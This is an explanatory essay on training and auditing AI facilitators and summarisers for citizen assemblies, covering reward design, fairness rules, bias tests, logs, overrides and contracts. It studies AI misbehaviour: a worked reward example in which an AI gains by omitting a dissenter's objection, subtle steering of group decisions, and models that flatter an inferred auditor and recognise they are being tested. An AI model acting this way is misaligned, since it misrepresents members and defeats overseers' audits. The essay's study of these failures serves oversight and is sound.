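Developers can train an AI summariser on the same transcript thousands of times, but each question a facilitator asks changes what people say next, so every training attempt needs a new conversation. Real groups can't hold that many conversations, but LLMs can play the group members. Liu and colleagues list one facilitator that other researchers trained this way, for simulated group counselling, and note that it was not evaluated with real people.

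Liu and colleagues cite research showing that groups of LLMs behave differently from groups of people and don't reproduce the way human conflicts develop. An AI that practises facilitating simulated groups could learn bad habits. If their members always answer when the AI calls on them, it will never learn that a public request can embarrass someone. If they give way easily, it may learn that pressing for agreement works. Liu and colleagues therefore used real conversations, though a recording can't show how people would have responded if the facilitator had acted differently.

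Simulated groups are safer for rehearsing rare events, such as a member walking out, as long as developers then test the AI with people. They can also help train human facilitators. In *FaciliTrain* (2026), learners practise five techniques with a simulated group, then receive feedback from an AI. A person can recognise an unrealistic reply and ignore it, while an AI trained with reinforcement learning would adapt to it. People trained this way can also help groups in their own communities, which would ease the shortage of facilitators.

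### Why participants' ratings are a poor target

Even if a judge predicted participants' ratings perfectly, training on its scores could produce a bad facilitator, because participants can misjudge the facilitation. In the charity study by Parisi and colleagues, people credited AI facilitators with including everyone, but participation was no more equal.

Training on participants' preferences from that study could also reward an AI for talking too much. Claude 4.5 Haiku wrote an average of 226 words per discussion, compared with 539 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 579 for GPT-5 mini. Haiku's groups sent slightly more messages than the others, but participants liked Haiku least. The models differed in other ways, so length may not be why. Still, training on these preferences would have favoured the two models that left members less room to speak.

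Participants can't give an AI a lower rating for steering they didn't notice. Their ratings are more useful for things only they know, such as whether they felt pressured or whether the AI misrepresented them.

### Average approval or the least satisfied member

A developer who trains an AI to seek approval also has to choose between rules such as the utilitarian and Rawlsian ones. Both picked the same bus-lane statement, but they can disagree. Suppose a reward model predicts how much three people would approve of two statements, out of 10:

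| Statement | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The utilitarian rule goes by the average and chooses A. The Rawlsian rule goes by the lowest score and chooses B. Bakker and colleagues used a formula that covers both rules and everything in between:

> *W* = ((*u*₁^(1−α) + *u*₂^(1−α) + *u*₃^(1−α)) / 3)^(1/(1−α))

Here *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ are the three people's scores, and α sets how much inequality counts against a statement. When α is 0, the formula gives the average. When α is 2, A scores 5.4 and B scores 6, so B wins. As α grows, the result approaches the lowest score. (When α is exactly 1, the formula becomes the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, and A narrowly wins by 6.2 to 6.)

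Maximising the average lets Ana and Ben's enthusiasm outweigh Chloe's objection. Maximising the lowest score protects Chloe, but it gives a lot of power to anyone who dislikes every option. It is also more sensitive to the reward model's mistakes, because one wrongly low prediction can cause a good statement to be rejected.

When Bakker and colleagues tried different versions of the rule on real groups, neither the average rating nor the lowest one changed reliably. They think the statements with the highest average may already have reflected minority views. Or the 16 candidates may have been too similar for the rule to matter.

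### Applying fairness while the AI writes

In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) apply the fairness rule while the AI writes the statement, so a fair result doesn't depend on the AI happening to produce a fair candidate. Their method needs only each member's written opinion, not ratings.

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each member, the method gives a model that member's opinion and checks how likely the model would be to write each possible next token. Suppose a draft so far says "Build the bus lane". A supporter's model gives "now" a probability of 0.5, but Denise's gives it 0.01. For "once the taxi bay has moved", the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.3. The method prefers the second option because its lowest probability, 0.2, is higher than the first option's, 0.01.

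If the AI chose only the best next token each time, it might drift towards vague, noncommittal wording. One version of the method therefore keeps the four best partial drafts at every step, so it can accept a contentious opening if a later condition makes the whole sentence acceptable.

Blair and Larson scored each statement by how unlikely it was according to the model representing the least satisfied member, so lower scores are better. Their method averaged 2.87, compared with 6.35 for choosing the best of four finished statements and 15.69 for the Habermas Machine's original statements.

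This comparison is biased towards their method, which searched for text that would score well on almost the same measure. It also covered only three questions, and no people rated the statements. In a separate test with 42 people's opinions on abortion, the model's probabilities matched their ratings only weakly, though the match improved when the model saw more of each opinion.

Blair and Larson's strongest guarantee is for a lottery among statements. If two members want only A and one wants only B, A gets a two-thirds chance and B gets one-third. No subgroup could do better by allocating its own share of the probability. An assembly could use such a lottery to decide which draft to discuss first, but it shouldn't choose its recommendations at random. Like Revel and Pénigaud, Blair and Larson don't want such statements to be binding.

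### A sketch of a training objective

The following formula is only an illustration, and nobody has tested it. It shows how a developer might combine several goals for an AI that facilitates a discussion and drafts the group's statement:

> Score = approval + fidelity − 0.5 × excess length − steering

Each term runs from 0 to 1:

- **Approval** is halfway between the group's average approval and that of its least satisfied member.
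- **Fidelity** is the share of members who confirm that the AI reported their views correctly.
- **Excess length** is the share of the AI's words that go over a set limit.
- **Steering** is how much the group's decision depends on something irrelevant, such as which proposal the AI reads out first.

This is narrower than steering in general, because penalizing the AI for every change in the outcome would teach it not to draw out Denise's point. Suppose groups set the price of a parking permit at £52 on average when the AI reads out the lowest proposal first, and at £60 when it reads out the highest first. The £8 difference comes from the order, not from anyone's reasons, so the AI should lose points for it.

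Adding the terms together has a serious flaw, because the AI can make up for a loss on one with a gain on another. Suppose the AI leaves Denise's objection out of the ten residents' statement. Fidelity falls by 0.1, because one member in ten says the AI misreported her. But the eight supporters like the new version more, which raises average approval by 0.25, while the shopkeeper's score stays the same and is still the lowest. The approval term therefore rises by 0.125, and the AI gains 0.025 overall by omitting Denise's objection.

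A better design would make fidelity a requirement. The AI would discard any draft that misrepresents a member, then use the other terms to choose among the rest.

Members can't check thousands of drafts during training, so a model would have to predict their answers, and it would make mistakes. Measuring how much the AI steers members takes many real groups, which is too expensive to repeat at every training step. A developer could use predicted approval, predicted fidelity and length to train several versions of the AI, then test them with real groups before choosing one.

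## Auditing an AI before, during and after an assembly

Even a carefully trained AI can treat people unfairly, and members at a single table would rarely notice. An audit checks the AI's conduct against the organisers' published standards. Auditors can run many checks before the assembly by replaying practice discussions, but some problems appear only when real people use the AI.

### Before: change one thing and compare

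#### Swap tests

In a swap test, auditors replay a discussion with the sides' positions or the speakers' identities exchanged. Suppose they have the AI summarise 50 practice transcripts, each with eight supporters of a bus lane and one opponent, and a mirror version of each. They then calculate:

> Swap gap = average of (*m* for the original − *m* for the mirror version)

Here *m* is whatever the auditors want to compare, such as the share of the lone dissenter's points that the summary keeps. If the AI keeps 70% of those points when the dissenter opposes the lane and 90% when the dissenter supports it, the gap is −20 percentage points, which means the AI treats opponents worse.

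Mirror versions are hard to write because an argument, such as one about lost parking, may have no equally strong counterpart on the other side. A difference in how the AI treats the two could then reflect the arguments rather than the AI. Identity swaps avoid this problem because auditors change only the speaker's name, job or stated politics and keep the argument the same.

A model's answers can change a lot depending on who appears to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six LLMs on 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party. With no information about who was asking, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' on 70 to 77% of questions. When the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, this fell to between 14 and 43%. The models also seemed to recognise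 that they were being tested. When asked who was probably behind the questions, they named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies.

An audit that looks like a questionnaire may measure how the AI treats researchers, so auditors should use transcripts that resemble the assembly's own discussions. They should also count refusals as results, because an AI that declines to summarise one side's angrier remarks has treated that side differently. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) counted refusals as results in 7,500 conversations in which the user's politics varied randomly.

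#### Order tests

An order test gives the AI the same contributions in different orders. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measure the effect like this:

> Order gap = highest score in any order − lowest score in any order

Suppose auditors produce 20 summaries for each order. Denise's point about the taxi bay appears in 19 of them when she speaks first, 16 when she speaks last and 12 when she speaks in the middle. The order gap is 95% − 60%, or 35 percentage points. Chance alone would produce some gap, so auditors should also run several batches in the same order to see how much the results vary.

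Ten comments can appear in more than 3.6 million orders. Instead of testing them all, auditors can rotate the list so that each comment appears in each position once, which requires only ten orders.

Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, tested the effect of article order using 40 sets of three news articles about abortion: one supportive, one neutral and one opposed. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a "neutral" overview of each set in all six orders. The overviews were closer in meaning to whichever article came first, by 0.02 to 0.04 on a measure with a maximum of 1. A measure of word overlap showed no reliable difference. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) found almost no order effect in news summaries, but it relied on word overlap, so it could have missed an effect like Ma's.

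Li and colleagues found that larger models were usually less sensitive to order, and that models which reason at length before answering were almost unaffected by it. But GPT-5.2's order gap on multiple-choice questions was still much larger in Chinese (20.8 points) than in English (3.6). Answering such questions is a different task from summarising a discussion, but a multilingual assembly has good reason to run its tests in every language it uses.

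#### Leave-one-out tests

To find out whether one person's contribution affected a summary, auditors can remove it and have the AI write the summary again. The AI's wording varies anyway, so they subtract the ordinary variation:

> Influence = change without the person − change when the AI rewrites the summary with everyone included

Auditors can measure how much a summary changes by counting the claims that appear or disappear. If the claim about the taxi bay disappears when Denise's contributions are removed, and ordinary rewrites of the summary keep every claim, her influence is 1. If removing her contributions changes nothing, the AI probably ignored her.

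Removing one of the eight supporters may also change nothing, because seven others made the same point, so auditors should repeat the test with everyone who holds a particular view removed. Zaghouani proposes a similar test for individual clauses, and estimates that it would take about 15 minutes for 500 participants and make tracing the sources 50 to 60% more expensive. Computing for the whole analysis would still cost only about eight dollars.

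### During: records, overrides and appeals

Auditors need a full log of each session because they can't reconstruct it from the AI's final summary. The log should record the model version, its instructions, everything it received and wrote, and every correction, pause and override, with the time and reason for each.

The log should also cover moments when the AI stays silent. If the AI scores possible interventions before it speaks, as the facilitator built by Córdova and colleagues does, auditors could use the saved scores to check whether it considered inviting a quiet member to speak and whether it applied the same standard at every table.

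The human facilitator should be able to silence the AI immediately and explain why afterwards. At a table without a facilitator, any member should be able to pause the AI. Overrides can introduce bias too, for instance if a facilitator deletes only the points against a proposal. Auditors should therefore check overrides as closely as they check the AI.

Zaghouani would let facilitators veto any AI output if they record a reason, and let participants force a reconsideration if 20% of them agree, which is 30 people in an assembly of 150. This threshold suits complaints that affect everyone, such as an AI that interrupts too often. It would be unfair to a single participant whom the AI had misreported, but Zaghouani would also let individuals challenge a clause that misrepresents what they said.

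The proposal's target is to answer challenges within four hours, which is too slow if members are voting in an hour. Members shouldn't vote on a text until the facilitator has dealt with every challenge to it. If the facilitator rejects Denise's challenge, she should be able to appeal to someone who doesn't work for the operator.

Since members may not check everything, auditors should also compare a random sample of the AI's sentences with the recording.

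### Whose questions reach the experts

Experts have time to answer only a few of the questions members propose, and in the Finnish assembly ChatGPT left out some of the most critical ones. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) develops an audit that organisers can run before the experts begin.

The audit uses a principle called justified representation. If 60 people share six places on a list of questions, any ten who want to know much the same thing have a claim to one place. The audit uses embeddings to measure how similar each person's question is to every other question. It then looks for the largest passed-over group, whose members are all closer to one missing question than any of them is to a question on the list.

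> Score = size of the largest passed-over group × places on the list ÷ number of participants

A list of questions passes if its score is below 1. Suppose six residents can ask two questions between them, so any three have a claim to one. Three of them ask about disabled parking, but the list covers only costs and bus times. If a question about the taxi bay would suit all three better than either question on the list, the score is 3 × 2 ÷ 6 = 1, and the list fails.

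De and colleagues applied this test to 12 past expert panels from deliberative polls on Stanford's platform. The human moderators' lists of questions failed in six of them. GPT-4o wrote 100 lists for each panel, and their average score failed in three. The largest panel had 293 people and room for 11 questions, so a group of about 27 was large enough to be entitled to one. The moderator's list left out a group of about 60, while GPT-4o's lists left out a group of about 28 on average.

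GPT-4o's average score was better than the moderator's in ten of the 12 panels, though sometimes only slightly. A program that selected from people's own questions passed every time. That was guaranteed because the program searched for the list with the best score, but the result shows that organisers can represent people well without rewriting their questions.

These results are more favourable to AI than those of the Finnish pilot, perhaps partly because De and colleagues told GPT-4o to avoid generic questions and keep the originals' style and level of detail. But the audit could also miss what went wrong in Finland. Embeddings may treat "How does the electricity exchange work?" as similar to "What would happen if Finland left the exchange?", although only the second challenges the expert. This rule also doesn't guarantee a place for a lone critic's question. De and colleagues haven't yet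 asked participants whether the similarity scores match what they wanted to know, so someone should still read the questions that the AI dropped.

### After: whose views the summary kept

Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, audited two summaries from Canada's consultation on its AI strategy. The government had used LLMs with human review to process the responses. Mahajan compared 2,496 responses on education and 2,757 on trust with the six-sentence summary of each topic, and gave every response a score:

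> Coverage = similarity between the response and the closest sentence in the summary

The summaries' average coverage was 0.51 for education and 0.53 for trust. Six responses picked at random would have scored 0.57 and 0.58, so Mahajan concludes that the summaries represented people worse than a random selection would. This may be too harsh, because members of the public may write more like one another than like a government summary, which would raise the random responses' scores regardless of their content.

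Mahajan counts people as "effectively excluded" if their coverage was more than one standard deviation below average, which applied to 17% on education and 15% on trust. These totals reveal little, because about 16% of any bell curve falls below that line, however good the summary. The breakdown by group is more informative. Those excluded included 88% of a group that distrusted technology and its oversight, but nobody from a group that wanted training in workforce skills. But the summaries didn't leave out all criticism, since less than 1% of a group sceptical about AI in education fell below the line.

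#### Estimating the weight of each view

Mahajan studied what predicted coverage using regression, which estimates how each of several factors relates to a result when the others stay the same. On education, coverage fell by 0.083 for each standard deviation increase in how unusual a response was for its topic, and rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation increase in length. The first result is partly due to how coverage is measured, since unusual text is harder to match. The second means that the views of people who write briefly may be covered less.

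Auditors can also use regression to estimate how much weight members' views had in a decision. Suppose many tables of ten, each with a majority of eight and a minority of two, set prices for parking permits:

> Group's price = *a* × majority's average price + *b* × minority's average price + error

If everyone's starting view counted equally, the majority's weight, *a*, would be 0.8 and the minority's, *b*, would be 0.2. If auditors instead find 0.9 and 0.1, each minority member's view counted for less than half as much as each majority member's (0.05 against about 0.11). The AI may not have caused this, because the minority may have heard good reasons to change their minds. Auditors should therefore compare the weights with those in groups without AI. Estimating a separate weight for every member would take far more decisions than most assemblies make.

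### Why one assembly can't reveal subtle steering

When auditors compare groups with and without AI, subtle steering is hard to separate from ordinary differences between groups. If each group works both with and without the AI, the standard formula is:

> Groups needed = ((*z*₁ + *z*₂) ÷ *d*)²

Here *d* is the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts across groups. The value of *z*₁ depends on how strictly researchers guard against false alarms, and *z*₂ on how confident they want to be of detecting a real effect.

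Parisi and colleagues planned their second charity study to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.19 on consensus. They set the significance level at 0.025, half the usual 0.05, because they were comparing two facilitators with none. This makes *z*₁ 2.241 and *z*₂ 0.842, which add up to 3.083. They therefore needed (3.083 ÷ 0.19)², or 264 groups after rounding up, but only 225 finished.

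Suppose the AI's effect on the price of a parking permit varies between groups with a standard deviation of £20. With the same confidence and significance level, auditors would need:

| Average shift in price | *d* | Groups needed | Assemblies with 20 tables each |
|---|---|---|---|
| £16 | 0.8 | 15 | 1 |
| £10 | 0.5 | 39 | 2 |
| £3.80 | 0.19 | 264 | 14 |
| £2 | 0.1 | 951 | 48 |

An audit of a single assembly could detect a £16 shift but would probably miss one of £3.80. These figures are optimistic, because tables in the same assembly hear the same experts and influence one another in full sessions. Auditors who find no steering should therefore report the smallest shift they could have detected.

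Organisers can pool evidence from many assemblies if they use the same AI and the same measures, and decide beforehand which direction of steering to look for. If the AI steers groups towards higher prices in one city and lower prices in another, the average shift in price may be zero. But it may have steered groups in both cities towards the first proposal it read out, which auditors could detect by measuring the shift towards that proposal.

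Auditors can run swap and order tests thousands of times without recruiting anyone, so these tests can detect small biases in what the AI writes, although they can't measure steering itself.

### Speaking and feeling included

Auditors should measure how much people participated separately from how included they felt. They can calculate each member's share of the words and speaking time from the log, and use a private survey to find out whether members felt heard. Comparing the two measures for each person is more useful than comparing averages. It can identify members who spoke often but felt ignored, possibly because nobody responded, as well as members who said little but felt included, who may have preferred to listen.

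Parisi and colleagues also report that participants trusted the process more in the same conditions where the facilitators shifted decisions. They recommend separately measuring agreement, what groups choose, how people take part and what they think of the process.

### Who should audit, and with what access

The company that sells the AI, the operator that runs it and the council that wants an answer all have a stake in a good result. An outside auditor, such as a university team, should run the main tests and publish the findings without needing anyone's approval. The council may have to pay, but it should agree the fee and the tests before it knows the outcome.

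Small assemblies can't each afford a full audit. A national body could test the common tools once, leaving each organiser to check its own instructions, languages and logs.

Auditors need to run the exact system that members will use, including its hidden instructions. Weinberg warns that public bodies often waive their right to audit such systems or exercise it poorly. The contract should include that right, because a company has little reason to grant it after the sale.

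An LLM can help auditors search thousands of pages. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, in *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies*, use LLMs to trace how suggestions in an assembly's transcripts become recommendations or drop out. But people should judge whether a summary is fair, because general-purpose LLMs' ratings matched people's only weakly in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*

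*Rules Before Oracles* (Syed, Zanker and Silaghi, 2026) argues that access for auditors isn't enough. The paper studies how to choose the arguments people read before a binding vote, and calls for a published rule whose results anyone can recompute. It compares an AI whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct to an accurate vote count that nobody can check. In its simulations, lists chosen by such a rule covered nearly as many different reasons as the best possible lists. But when every simulated participant gave proper reasons, the rule covered no more of them than a random selection did.

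Their argument is weaker for a draft that members can discuss, rewrite and reject than for choices that members never see, such as which comments from other tables they get to read. A simple published rule would be safer than an LLM for those choices.

### Open records and private remarks

A full public transcript would let anyone repeat the audit, but it could also identify members such as Denise. Zaghouani warns that detailed records of who said what may discourage people from speaking frankly, and suggests letting participants choose how much others can see.

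Auditors should see the full record under a duty of confidentiality, and each member should see the parts about themselves. The public should see the AI's instructions, the test results and the number of overrides and appeals, with examples that the people concerned have agreed to share.

The notice to members has to match these arrangements. If it says that only the operator and the AI company can access the recording, the auditors can't use the recording. If it promises deletion 30 days after the final report, the auditors have to finish any test that needs the transcript by then. They can keep anonymous totals for pooling, but nobody can repeat the full audit later. Organisers could ask members for separate permission to keep their words longer.

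### When the model changes

An update can invalidate earlier tests. On English multiple-choice questions, Li and colleagues found an order gap of 1.6 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 8.1 for the newer DeepSeek-V4 when the models answered directly. When told to think step by step, the newer model had the smaller gap, at 1.5 points compared with 3.4. So organisers can't assume that a newer model is fairer, or that a test still applies after someone edits the instructions.

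Weinberg points out that companies can change their systems without asking the public bodies that use them. The contract should require the same model version for the whole assembly. If the company has to replace it, for example to repair a security flaw, auditors should rerun the same tests before members use the new version. People should do the AI's work until then.

### What the rules require

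Weinberg finds no established international standard or certification for AI in public deliberation, although such standards exist for election technology. Weinberg suggests that bodies such as the OECD and the International Organization for Standardization should set minimum requirements for transparency, audits and the protection of minority views.

The OECD's questionnaire for evaluating deliberative processes asks who had the final say over the design and whether members understood the question. An evaluator could also ask who was able to change the AI's instructions and whether anyone did.

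EU law does little to fill the gap. Article 50 of the AI Act requires notices and labels but not tests of whether a summary treats people fairly. Syed and colleagues note that the Digital Services Act makes very large platforms disclose how they decide what to recommend, but an assembly's discussion tool is far too small to count as one.

For now, an assembly's main protection is the contract its organisers sign. It should guarantee access for auditors, a fixed model version, complete logs and the right to stop using the AI without a penalty, and specify what happens if the AI fails a test. Weinberg would bar any tool that protects dissenting and uncommon views less well than human summarisers do. To apply that rule, auditors would need to have people summarise the same discussions and test their summaries in the same way.
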